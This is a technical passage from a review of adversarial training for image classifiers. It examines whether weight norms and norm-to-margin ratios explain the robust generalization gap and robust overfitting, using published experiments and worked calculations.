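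The smallest norm that achieves a given margin cannot fall as the perturbation radius grows, in either deep or linear networks. This is because a network that keeps every score above that margin within a radius of 8/255 also does so within any smaller radius, including zero. It remains unclear how much the smallest norm rises and whether training comes close to it.

Research on how large a network must be to fit attacked images gives some indirect evidence. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a related difficulty: memorising adversarial examples with random labels requires a much more complicated decision boundary than memorising unperturbed images. Li and Li compare the number of weights that three kinds of classifier need, for N training images with D input values each:

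| What the classifier achieves | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Low error on unperturbed images | Polynomial in D (assumed) |
| The same, plus low robust error on the training set | Polynomial in D, plus about N × D |
| Low robust error on new images | Exponential in D in the worst case |

Fitting the attacked training images therefore takes far fewer parameters than being robust on new ones. For CIFAR-10, N × D is about 154 million, which is still large. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, that many parameters are sufficient, but they may not be necessary. Li and Li suggest that this difference in parameter count may lead adversarial training to networks that memorise robustly, meaning that they classify unperturbed test images well and withstand attacks on the training images, but not on the test images.

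These results count weights, not norms, so they do not test the hypothesis of Xiao and colleagues directly. But the proof constructs a memorising network, and we can work out what the construction does to the norms. It starts with a network that classifies unperturbed images well. Around each training image, it then adds a correction that forces the right label within the radius and disappears outside it. If d is the distance from the training image, two ReLU units can switch the correction on and off, for example with

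$$\rho\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon+\tau-d}{\tau}\right)-\rho\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon-d}{\tau}\right).$$

This expression is 1 when d is at most ε, 0 when d is at least ε + τ, and falls linearly between the two.

Each of these units has an incoming weight of size 1/τ and an outgoing weight of size 1. N corrections require 2N units, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument for rescaled hidden units, the product of the two layers' norms is at least 2N/τ however we rescale the units, or 100,000/τ for 50,000 training images. If the regions around the training images don't overlap, the corrections don't get steeper as N grows, because only one is active at any point and its slope with respect to d is at most 1/τ.

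In this network, the Frobenius norms grow with the number of memorised images even though the corrections don't get steeper. That would explain how fitting attacked images can require much larger norms than the Lipschitz bound does. However, another construction might fit the same images with much smaller norms.

The example also gives another possible explanation for any link between norms and the gap. The corrections protect small regions around the training images but do nothing for the test images, so memorisation produces both the large norm and the large gap. Shrinking the norm would help only if it led the network to fit the training images differently.

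### Training without weight decay

The smallest norm matters only if training tends towards it. Theorems about implicit bias address whether this happens in networks trained without weight decay. Implicit bias is the tendency of gradient descent to pick a particular solution when many would fit the data.

In a homogeneous network, such as a ReLU network without biases, scaling up the weights also scales up the margins on attacked images. Once the network classifies every attacked training image correctly, the cross-entropy loss can therefore approach zero only if the weight norm grows without limit, as in standard training.

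The single training example shows how fast. With the exponential loss, input 1, label +1 and a starting weight of zero, gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$w(t)=\frac{\log\big(1+(1-\varepsilon)^2t\big)}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where t is the total of the learning rates so far.

| Training time t | Weight without attack | Weight at ε = 0.9 | Norm-to-margin ratio at ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
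| 1 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 46 | 10 |

Early in training, the attacked classifier has the smaller weight because the attack weakens the signal it learns from, but by t = 100 it has the larger weight. Which classifier has the larger norm therefore depends on when training stops, whereas the ratio of the weight to the attacked margin is 10 throughout.

Li and colleagues proved a similar growth rate for any separable dataset under Euclidean attacks, with the norm growing at least as fast as log t / (g − ε), apart from smaller terms. In their experiment with four training points, a best margin of 1 and an attack radius of 0.95, the norm grew much faster in adversarial training than in standard training, even though the adversarial run's learning rate was a tenth as large. The weights tended towards the same direction in both runs, and got there sooner in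 adversarial training.

For deep networks, the direction of the weights is harder to pin down. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) covers standard training. It shows that after dividing the weights by their overall norm, gradient descent tends towards a stationary point of the following problem, with ε = 0:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y_i\,f(x_i+\delta;\theta)\ge1\;\text{ for all } i.$$

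To a first approximation, no small change in the weights at a stationary point reduces the norm without violating one of the conditions. Lyu and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to adversarial training with PGD and with one-step attacks. In this setting, the direction of the weights tends towards a stationary point of a problem that maximises the margin on the adversarial examples.

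Lyu and Zhu also studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. On linearly separable data, the product of the weight matrices converges to the direction of the classifier with the largest margin on the unattacked images. In the limit, attacking the images during training therefore doesn't change the network's decisions, just as in the example with norms of 1, 2 and 10.

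Minimising the norm at a fixed margin is equivalent to maximising the margin at a fixed norm, as *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) notes for training without attacks. Both therefore minimise the ratio of norm to margin, while the norm itself diverges. As with weight decay, the smallest sum of squares also gives the smallest product of layer norms, so the best solution has the smallest possible norm-to-margin ratio W, if W uses the smallest attacked margin instead of the 5th percentile.

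If training always found the best solution, W could not be smaller after adversarial training than after standard training, because the conditions only get stricter as the radius grows. A larger W would then follow from the definition of the problem, whether or not it was related to generalization. But training may not find the best solution. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* shows that even in two-layer ReLU networks, the stationary point may not be a local optimum. Two training runs could therefore end at stationary points with quite different ratios, and these theorems do not rule out a smaller ratio for the adversarially trained network.

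## Weight norms and the gap across training epochs and perturbation radii

Xiao and colleagues suggest that solutions with large weight norms generalize poorly and so lead to robust overfitting, the rise in robust test error late in adversarial training. We can check this within a single training run, because the architecture, training set and attack stay the same across epochs and only the weights and the margin can change the bound. If the norm-to-margin ratio determines the gap, the two should rise together.

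A similar check is to compare networks trained at different perturbation radii. The radius itself barely changes the bound, so if the gap grows with the radius, the ratio should grow too.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a wide residual network and tracked its robust test error over 200 epochs. They used the same learning rates and weight decay that Xiao and colleagues later used for their VGG networks, and first lowered the learning rate after epoch 100. Robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly afterward, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training while robust training error kept falling.

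The same thing happened on every dataset tested, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Attack and radius | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
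| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figures are the least certain. They come from further training of a network that other researchers had released, and the error still varied by several points between epochs at the end of training.

In the CIFAR-10 run with the ℓ∞ attack, standard test error fell slightly while robust test error rose. Standard error was 13.9% when robust error was lowest and 13.4% at the end of training. Over the same epochs, the share of test images that the network classified correctly without the attack but incorrectly under it grew from 29.3% to 38.0%, so the network's decisions became less stable around test images.

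The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps a copy of the network saved before the error rises. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and kept the copy that did best on them. For a smaller residual network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% of the best copy from the run. Early stopping also brought plain adversarial training level with TRADES, a later method that balances errors on unperturbed images against stability under attack. The reported robust error of 43.4% for TRADES also came from an early copy. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

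Early stopping restores all the weights to an earlier state, so it would work whichever property of the weights deteriorates later. Its success therefore does not show why the network gets worse.

Robust overfitting also occurs without a sudden drop in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues lowered the rate in small steps, linearly and along a cosine curve, and robust test error still rose before the end of each run. On SVHN, where they started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the error rose before the first drop. Under the Euclidean attack, it began rising after only nine epochs. They suggest that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate is low enough, and that the SVHN runs started below that level.

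### What the ratio would have to do

The robust generalization gap can grow while robust test error is still falling, so a growing gap does not necessarily mean robust overfitting. The change in the gap between two epochs is the change in test error minus the change in training error. If test error falls by 5 points and training error by 10, the gap grows by 5 points. In the CIFAR-10 run, the gap grew by more than 8.2 points after the best epoch, because training error fell while test error rose, but it had probably been growing for some time before that. The norm explanation therefore requires the ratio to rise whenever the gap does, including in epochs when robust test error is still improving.

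This is hard to check with the usual definition of the ratio, which uses the 5th percentile of the margins on attacked training images. That percentile is negative when the network misclassifies more than 5% of those images, and a negative margin gives no bound. Xiao and colleagues avoid the problem because their finished networks fit nearly all the attacked images. The ratio as they define it is not meaningful earlier in a run, probably including the epoch with the lowest robust test error.

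We can avoid this by using a higher percentile, such as the median, which becomes positive once robust training error falls below 50%. We can also fix γ at a value such as 1 for the whole run. The bound's complexity term then depends only on the product of layer norms, and the bound limits the difference between robust test error and the share of attacked training images with a margin of at most γ. Either choice gives a curve that we can compare with the gap.

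### Norms and margins during training

No study discussed here reports how the norm-to-margin ratio changes during training, so it is unknown whether the ratio rises during robust overfitting. The main experiments of Xiao and colleagues compare networks at the end of training, and Rice and colleagues report errors but no norms.

*Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) provides the closest measurement, examining robust overfitting in a wide residual network at several strengths of weight decay. Each run used seven-step PGD for 200 epochs, with a cosine learning-rate schedule starting at 0.1. The plots show robust validation results over time, with line thickness indicating the size of the weight-norm penalty. According to the paper, when the cross-entropy loss dominates the penalty, the norm is hard to reduce and robust validation results stop improving steadily late in the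 run. The cross-entropy loss becomes hard to reduce when the penalty dominates.

This agrees with the norm explanation, but the penalty is a poor substitute for the ratio. It leaves out the margin, and it depends on the sum of the squared weights, which can stay the same while the product of layer norms changes. For example, two layers with norms 1 and 7 have the same sum of squares as two layers with norm 5, which is 50, but the product is 7 in the first case and 25 in the second.

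*Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) shows that slowing changes to the weights late in training prevents robust overfitting in two residual networks. Plain adversarial training lost a good deal of robust accuracy after the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, while the paper's method, which rescales the weight updates, lost none. The method's average scaling coefficient became very small late in training, so the weights could have changed little from then on. Like early stopping, this limits changes in every property of the weights at once, including their norms, their directions and the margins.

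*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) estimates the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. The eigenvalues keep rising as adversarial training continues, and the paper links this rise to the gradual loss of robust test accuracy in later epochs. Tracking norms and margins in the same way would show whether they also change with the gap.

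Some theory does connect norms with the number of epochs. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, bound how far an attack can move the output of a graph neural network, which classifies the nodes of a network of linked items. After t epochs, each layer contributes the factor

$$2^t\|W_0\|+2^{t+1}\|W_*\|,$$

where W₀ is the layer's initial weight matrix and W\* is the matrix to which gradient descent converges. If both have norm 1, the factor is 3,072 after ten epochs. But a layer that converges to W\* ends up with a norm close to 1. The growth comes from the way the proof tracks the weights, and Ennadir and colleagues note that it becomes roughly linear when the learning rate is small. The theorem limits how much the norms can grow, so it gives no reason to expect that they do. It also concerns sensitivity to attack and not the robust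 generalization gap.

### Learning rate, weight decay and batch normalization

A record of raw weight norms would be hard to interpret for most image networks because they use batch normalization. With batch normalization, the learning rate and weight decay largely determine the norms.

If a layer's output goes straight into batch normalization, the length of its weight vector w doesn't affect the loss. The loss therefore has no slope in the direction of w, so its gradient is perpendicular to w. A step at right angles to a vector always makes it longer. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, and a step of length 1 at right angles to it leads to (2.2, 4.6), which has length about 5.1. Gradient steps therefore lengthen the weights, and only weight decay shortens them.

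With learning rate η and weight decay λ, one update changes the squared length to

$$\|w_{\text{new}}\|^2=(1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w\|^2+\eta^2\|g\|^2 .$$

The gradient also gets smaller as the weights get longer, because the same step turns a long vector less than a short one. If G is the size of the gradient when w has length 1, then ‖g‖ = G/‖w‖. The lengthening and the shortening balance when 2ηλ‖w‖² is about equal to η²G²/‖w‖², which gives

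$$\|w\|=\left(\frac{\eta\,G^2}{2\lambda}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Van Laarhoven (2017), Li and Arora (2019) and Wan and colleagues (2020) analysed these dynamics for ordinary training, and the argument also applies to gradients computed on attacked images. The network's fit to its training data affects the balanced length only through G. If the gradients halve in size as the fit improves, the balanced length falls by 29%.

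We can work out what this means for the schedule that Rice and colleagues used. The first 100 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.1, are long enough for a normalized layer to reach its balanced length. The rate then drops to 0.01, and the balanced length falls by 44% if G stays the same. The layer approaches this new length slowly. At each update, weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.999995. With batches of 128 images, an epoch has 391 updates, so there are 19,550 updates in the 50 epochs before the next drop, and

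$$0.999995^{19{,}550}\approx0.907.$$

Weight decay alone shrinks the layer's weight norm by about 9%. Gradient updates lengthen the weights, so including them, with G fixed, reduces the shrinkage to about 8%. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, each update eventually has roughly ten times the effect, so weight decay alone would shrink the norm by about 62%.

Robust test error climbs during these epochs. If 19 normalized layers each shrank by 9%, the product of their norms would fall to about a sixth while the gap grew. For the norms to stay level under the lower learning rate, G would eventually have to grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

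The calculation is exact only for layers that feed directly into batch normalization. About half the convolutions in Rice and colleagues' residual networks do. The networks add the output of the other convolutions to that of earlier layers before normalizing it.

The norm explanation could still hold if the raw norms fell, because the theorem applies to the fused weights. The norms of the fused weights depend on the learned scales and the directions of the raw weights, but not on the raw weights' lengths, so they could rise while the raw norms fall. A useful record would have to include the fused norms.

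### Weight decay and the onset of robust overfitting

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that weaker weight decay speeds up training but makes overfitting more likely. Its experiments on a wide residual network with a weight decay of 1×10⁻⁴ or 2×10⁻⁴ lowered the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting set in, instead of at epochs 100 and 105. The resulting networks were as accurate on unperturbed images as those trained with a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, but less robust.

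On its own, this supports the norm explanation, since weaker decay leads to larger weights. But batch normalization suggests another reading. The speed at which a normalized layer changes direction depends on η/‖w‖², which is often called the effective learning rate. At the balanced length, it equals

$$\frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}=\frac{\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}}{G}.$$

Cutting the weight decay to a tenth therefore lowers the effective learning rate by the same factor as cutting the learning rate to a tenth. The two cuts have opposite effects on the raw norm, as the following figures for a fixed G show.

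| Change | Balanced weight norm | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate divided by 10 | Falls by 44% | Falls by 68% |
| Weight decay divided by 10 | Rises by 78% | Falls by 68% |

Robust overfitting tends to follow both changes. A lower effective learning rate could explain both cases, while a larger raw norm could explain only the one with weaker weight decay. Fused norms might rise in both cases, but nobody has reported them.

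### Training for more than 1,000 epochs

In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 for very many epochs, using PGD and a fixed learning rate. In a relatively large network, robust test error fell, rose and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and in a small one it only fell.

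Researchers call the second fall epoch-wise double descent. Rice and colleagues treated robust overfitting and double descent as separate phenomena because their networks got worse with longer training but better with greater width. Dong and colleagues argue that training runs of the usual length end too early to show the second fall.

If the large network already fits nearly all the attacked training images by then, the gap also shrinks when test error falls the second time. For the norm explanation to hold, the ratio must peak and fall again at around the same time. The raw norms of normalized layers probably would not peak this way, since a fixed learning rate lets them reach their balanced length long before epoch 1,000. Dong and colleagues report no norms, so the prediction remains untested.

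### How the radius enters the bound

The radius appears explicitly in the bound of Xiao and colleagues only through the factor B + ε. For pixel values from 0 to 1, this factor is 1.008 at a radius of 2/255 and 1.063 at 16/255, so an eightfold increase in the radius raises the bound by about 5% if the norms and the margin stay the same.

The radius plays a larger role in the bound from *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026), which limits the difference between the adversarial and the ordinary Rademacher complexity of a class of fully connected ReLU networks to the perturbation radius ε times the largest product of layer norms in the class. The bound has no separate factor for the network's width or the size of the images. It also has no factor of 1/√n, so it does not shrink with more data. For an ℓ∞ attack, the relevant norm is the (1,∞) norm, and the product of these norms is so large in the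 VGG-16 networks of Xiao and colleagues that the bound is uninformative for them.

The radius can therefore have a large effect on the bound of Xiao and colleagues only by changing the norms and margins of the trained networks. For linear classifiers on separable data, the smallest norm-to-margin ratio under a Euclidean attack of radius ε grows as 1/(g − ε), where g is the largest margin without an attack.

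Changing only the radius of the test attack changes the gap but not the weights. The adversarially trained VGG-19, for example, has two gaps with the same weights. A test of whether weight norms explain the gap therefore has to vary the radius used in training.

### Measurements of the gap at several radii

Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images with one-step attacks bounded in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, repeating the training ten times at each radius. In many cases, the gap between training and test accuracy grew with the perturbation radius, but more and more slowly. The gap was not much larger for wider and deeper networks. It was larger for images with 196 pixels than for images with 3,136.

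The concave shape differs from the linear prediction, since 1/(g − ε) rises ever more steeply as the radius approaches g. This is weak evidence against the norm explanation, because the gap cannot exceed 100 points and the curve must eventually flatten. A network may also fit fewer training images as the attack gets stronger, which narrows the gap for a reason unrelated to norms. Chu did not report norms alongside the gap.

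Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, studied logistic regression under a Euclidean attack, where a formula gives the worst perturbation exactly. Ten agents each had ten training examples with 200 features, and after every update they averaged their weights with their neighbours'. Over 15 trials, the robust generalization gap rose with both the perturbation radius and the number of training steps. The gap was smaller when all the agents were connected than when each one trained alone.

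Hosseini and colleagues had predicted both trends without using weight norms. For a constant learning rate μ and T steps, they proved that the expected gap is at most

$$2L_w\,\mu T\left(L_{wx}\,\varepsilon+\frac{L_w}{KN}\right).$$

K is the number of agents and N the number of examples per agent. The constant $L_w$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $L_{wx}$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the input. The bound grows because the attack makes the trained weights more sensitive to replacing a single training example. A gap that rises with the radius and the training time therefore doesn't favour the norm explanation over this sensitivity explanation.

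Weight norms may still have affected the gap in these simulations. Hosseini and colleagues flipped a tenth of the labels so that no linear classifier could separate the classes. The classes are then inseparable over the whole distribution, but a linear classifier can still fit 100 random training examples with 200 features, whatever their labels are. At small radii, the attack could therefore have increased the weights as the formula 1/(g − ε) describes.

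Larger weights can also widen this gap without changing any decision, because Hosseini and colleagues defined it using loss instead of error. Suppose a classifier gives an attacked training example a score of 3 in favour of the correct label and an attacked test example a score of −1. The logistic losses are 0.05 and 1.31, a difference of 1.26. Doubling the weights changes the scores to 6 and −2 and increases the difference to 2.12, although the classifier still gets the training example right and the test example wrong. A study of norms at several radii should report the gap in error as well as in loss.

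### Label noise as a reason for the effect of the radius

The evidence for deep networks on CIFAR-10 comes from Dong and colleagues, who adversarially trained a wide residual network on 5,000 images at several radii. They found that robust overfitting disappeared when the radius was small. They plotted robust test error rather than the gap, so their curves show when overfitting occurs but not how the gap varies with the radius.

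Dong and colleagues attribute the effect to wrong labels. Adversarial training gives each attacked image the label of the original, even if the attack has made a picture of a cat look somewhat like a dog. If the chance that the original label is still right drops from 100% to 90% for every image, the training set behaves as if a tenth of its labels were wrong. They prove a lower bound on this label noise whose main term is proportional to the perturbation radius.

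Two of their experiments separate label noise from other effects of perturbed inputs. In the first, they attacked the training images once, using a network they had already trained adversarially, and then ran ordinary training on those fixed images. This also led to clear overfitting at a large radius such as 16/255. In the second, they added random Gaussian noise, which does not push images towards other classes, and found no overfitting even at 80/255.

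They then changed the labels during adversarial training, giving each attacked image a mixture of its original label and the class probabilities from a network they had already trained adversarially. They tested a residual network on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. Robust accuracy fell from a peak of 47.35% to 41.42% at the end of training with ordinary labels, but only from 49.05% to 48.80% with the new ones.

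*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) argues that a network that memorises a wrong label in adversarial training must be wrong everywhere within the radius of that training point, rather than only at the point itself as in ordinary training. The paper's upper bound on robust error is therefore smaller at smaller radii, provided the radius is less than a third of the smallest distance between training points. The paper also proves that infinitely many networks can minimise the adversarial training loss and still generalize well.

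Label noise and weight norms could both contribute to robust overfitting. To memorise wrong labels, a network may need larger norms relative to its margin. The mixed labels of Dong and colleagues also remove a reason for the weights to grow. With an ordinary label, a higher score for the correct class always reduces the cross-entropy loss. With two classes and a target probability of 90%, the loss is smallest when the scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2, and a larger difference increases it. The mixed labels might therefore have prevented robust overfitting partly by limiting the norms. We would need the norms and margins from both runs to find out.

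### A test across epochs and radii

None of these studies recorded both weight norms and the gap at several training radii. Xiao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all trained their networks at a radius of 8/255.

One experiment could cover both epochs and radii by training the same architecture on CIFAR-10 at radii such as 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, with several random initializations for each. The experimenters should either use a network without batch normalization or fuse the normalization into the weights before computing the norms. After every epoch, they would record robust training and test error, the norm of each layer and the distribution of margins. The norms take very little computation, and training already produces scores for attacked images that can give approximate margins.

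Measuring each network's margin at its own training radius would make the ratio depend directly on that radius, so the experimenters should also attack all the networks at one common radius, such as 4/255. They should compare networks with similar robust training errors, so that they don't mistake a poor fit for good generalization.

The norm explanation would gain support if the ratio rose both with the training radius and within each run as the gap grew, and would lose support if the gap grew while the ratio stayed level or fell. Further runs with the mixed labels of Dong and colleagues would help separate the effect of norms from that of the radius, since those labels nearly eliminate robust overfitting at 8/255. If the ratio still rose as much in those runs as with ordinary labels, a rising ratio would not be enough to produce robust overfitting.

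Rice and colleagues have released their code, their training logs and the weights of some of their networks. Where both an early and a final copy of a network exist, researchers could compare their fused norms and margins without training new networks.

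## Weight norms and the gap across architectures, datasets and training methods

Kim and colleagues ran the largest test of whether weight norms predict the robust generalization gap. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings, and measured each network's gap. They then checked how well 17 quantities, several of them based on weight norms, predicted which of two networks had the larger gap.

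| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet18, WRN28-10, WRN34-10 |
| Training method | Standard, plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART |
| Attack steps during training | 1, 10 |
| Optimizer | SGD, adversarial weight perturbation |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| Random crops and flips | No, yes |
| Extra training images | No, yes |
| Early stopping | No, yes |

ResNet18 is a residual network with 18 layers, and the other two architectures are wide residual networks with 28 and 34 layers. MART, like TRADES, changes the loss used in adversarial training. Before each update, adversarial weight perturbation shifts both the weights and the images in directions that raise the loss.

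Standard training has no attack steps, so a full grid of these settings contains 1,344 networks, of which 192 are standard and 1,152 are adversarially trained. Many of these networks therefore have almost no robustness, which matters for the correlations below.

All the networks used a perturbation radius of 8/255 and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, so neither setting can explain differences between them. The norms vary only as a side effect of the other settings. The gaps, measured with ten steps of PGD, range from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks correctly classified every attacked training image, but none exceeded 65% accuracy on attacked test images.

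Kim and colleagues fused batch normalization into the weights before computing the product of layer norms, as the bound requires. They examined norms and margins separately instead of testing the norm-to-margin ratio, and they computed margins from the network's probabilities rather than its scores, so the published correlations can't be combined into a correlation for the ratio.

### Comparing the order of norms and gaps

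Kendall's rank correlation τ uses only the order of the networks. For every pair, we check whether the network with the larger norm also has the larger gap:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.18 means that the network with the larger norm also has the larger gap in 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Taking the logarithm or the square of the product of norms doesn't change τ, because neither changes the order.

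One τ for a mixed collection can be misleading. Consider six invented networks with two architectures and three batch sizes.

| Architecture | Batch size | Logarithm of the norm product | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 60 | 40 |
| A | 64 | 70 | 45 |
| A | 128 | 80 | 50 |
| B | 32 | 150 | 20 |
| B | 64 | 160 | 25 |
| B | 128 | 170 | 30 |

Within each architecture, a larger norm always comes with a larger gap, so norm and gap rank all six of these pairs in the same order. They rank the nine pairs that mix A and B in opposite orders, so τ for the whole collection is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

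Kim and colleagues report two summaries that separate such effects. The first, ψ, which Jiang and colleagues introduced, is the average of the τ values obtained by changing one setting while keeping all the others the same. In the example, ψ for architecture compares A with B at each batch size and equals −1. The second, π, is computed by holding one setting fixed, calculating τ over all the networks that share it, and averaging over the setting's values. In the example, π for architecture is 1.

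Kim and colleagues added π because the values of τ that go into ψ varied so much, but for some settings this variation is unavoidable. The number of attack steps is either 1 or 10, so each group contains only two networks and its τ must be 1 or −1. For the product of Frobenius norms, the average τ over these groups is 0.62. Any mixture of 1s and −1s with that average has a standard deviation of about 0.78, close to the 0.79 that Kim and colleagues report. The large standard deviation is therefore no reason to discount the result that the norm orders the two networks correctly in about 81% of these pairs.

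### Correlations between norms and the gap

Kim and colleagues computed a path norm in addition to the products of Frobenius and spectral norms. They squared every weight, fed the network an image whose entries were all 1, and added up the output scores. Unlike the product of Frobenius norms, the result doesn't depend on how the hidden units are scaled.

The table compares these three norms with two other predictors: the average cross-entropy loss on attacked training images and the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Values after ± are standard deviations across groups.

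| Networks compared | Frobenius product | Spectral product | Path norm | Attacked training loss | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.18 | −0.13 | 0.35 | −0.78 | −0.42 |
| Same architecture | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.13 | 0.35 ± 0.05 | −0.78 ± 0.01 | −0.42 ± 0.03 |
| Same training method | 0.15 ± 0.11 | −0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.27 ± 0.13 | −0.58 ± 0.39 | −0.45 ± 0.28 |
| Similar attacked training loss | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.13 | 0.25 ± 0.14 | −0.12 | −0.35 ± 0.16 |
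| Attacked training loss at most 1.5 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.63 | −0.76 | −0.63 |

The last row leaves out networks that barely fit the attacked training images. For comparison, a network that gives each of the ten classes the same probability has a loss of about 2.3. Kim and colleagues give the path norm's τ in this group as 0.68 in their main text but 0.63 in their appendix. The appendix also gives 0.68 for the same networks when the batch size is held fixed, which may be the source of the main text's figure.

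The product of Frobenius norms, which appears in the bound of Xiao and colleagues, correlates twice as strongly with the gap when we compare only networks with the same architecture. Architecture strongly affects the product. Kim and colleagues put the logarithm of the squared product at roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet18 and 140 to 200 for WRN28-10. If these are natural logarithms, the smallest product for WRN28-10 is about e²⁰, or 500 million, times the largest for ResNet18.

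Most of this difference comes from the architectures, not from training. Networks with more layers have more factors in the product of norms, and wider layers make those factors larger. Fusing batch normalization in the wide networks also inserts identity layers, which probably enter the product. An identity layer with 640 channels has a Frobenius norm of about 25 before any scaling, even though it leaves its input unchanged.

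The gap shows no comparable difference. The number of parameters, which depends only on the architecture, has a τ of −0.03 with the gap.

The norm correlates more weakly with the gap across architectures than within one. Each architecture accounts for 448 networks, so a third of all pairs share an architecture. τ is 0.37 for these pairs and 0.18 for all pairs, so it is roughly 0.09 for pairs with different architectures. The same calculation for the spectral product gives about −0.21. Its negative correlation therefore comes from comparing networks with different architectures, and within one architecture it has hardly any relation to the gap.

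Across architectures, the actual gap doesn't follow the bound. The bound includes the network's width and depth, which weakens the objection that it was never meant for comparing architectures. Both factors grow from ResNet18 to the wide networks, so including them would still predict larger gaps for the wide networks.

Within one architecture the evidence is better. When only one training setting changes, ψ for the product of Frobenius norms is positive every time.

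| Setting that changes | All networks | Attacked training loss at most 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Attack steps | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Optimizer | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Batch size | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Crops and flips | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Extra images | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Early stopping | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Architecture | 0.07 | −0.14 |

Kim and colleagues describe most norm-based measures as having low correlations by this summary. That description is too harsh for the Frobenius product, whose value is close to zero only for architecture. The correlation also doesn't depend on including standard networks, which have near-zero gaps. In the second column, which leaves those networks out, ψ for the training method is slightly higher.

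### Early stopping and the norms

The τ of 0.84 for early stopping is relevant to robust overfitting. An early-stopped network and its fully trained counterpart are in effect two points from the same kind of training run, and the later one usually has the larger gap. This τ means that the later network usually also has the larger product of fused norms. For the path norm, τ is 0.88.

The raw, unfused weights seem to show the opposite trend. Kim and colleagues also measured how far each layer's raw weights had moved from their starting values. Among networks that fit the attacked training images fairly well, ψ for early stopping is −0.40 for this distance, so networks with a larger gap tend to have stayed closer to their starting values. This agrees with the earlier calculation that weight decay shrinks normalized layers after the learning rate drops, even if their fused norms rise.

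These are still only two points per run, and they don't include the margin. Continued training also improves the fit to attacked training images, which widens the gap by itself.

### How much of the correlation comes from fitting the training set

Because the gap is test error minus training error, any measure that tracks training error will partly predict the gap, even if it contains no information about test images. If two networks both misclassify 50% of attacked test images, but one misclassifies no attacked training images and the other misclassifies 30%, their gaps are 50 and 20 percentage points.

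The loss on attacked training images is the clearest example. Its τ with the gap is −0.78, which means that the network with the lower loss has the larger gap in 89% of pairs. Its τ with accuracy on attacked test images is −0.58, so networks with a lower training loss also tend to be more accurate on those images. Their gaps are larger because their training accuracy increases by more than their test accuracy.

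The product of Frobenius norms follows a similar pattern. With the architecture fixed, its τ with the gap is 0.37, and its τ with robust test accuracy is 0.22 ± 0.08. Networks with larger norms in this collection therefore tend to be somewhat more accurate on attacked test images. Standard networks may account for part of this, since they have no robustness and probably smaller norms. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that large norms mainly hurt performance on the test set.

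To remove differences in fit, Kim and colleagues grouped networks whose attacked training losses were within 0.1 of one another. Within these groups, τ for the Frobenius product fell to 0.11, which means that about 55% of pairs were in the right order. Taken alone, this suggests that most of the correlation comes from differences in how well the networks fit the attacked training images.

However, the groups mix architectures, which probably makes 0.11 too low. Within the same groups, the number of parameters has a τ of −0.23 with the gap, so larger networks tend to have smaller gaps at a similar loss. Larger networks also have much larger norm products, which lowers the norm's correlation with the gap. A τ computed among networks that share both an architecture and a training loss would be more informative. Kim and colleagues don't report it, but anyone could compute it from their released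 networks and code.

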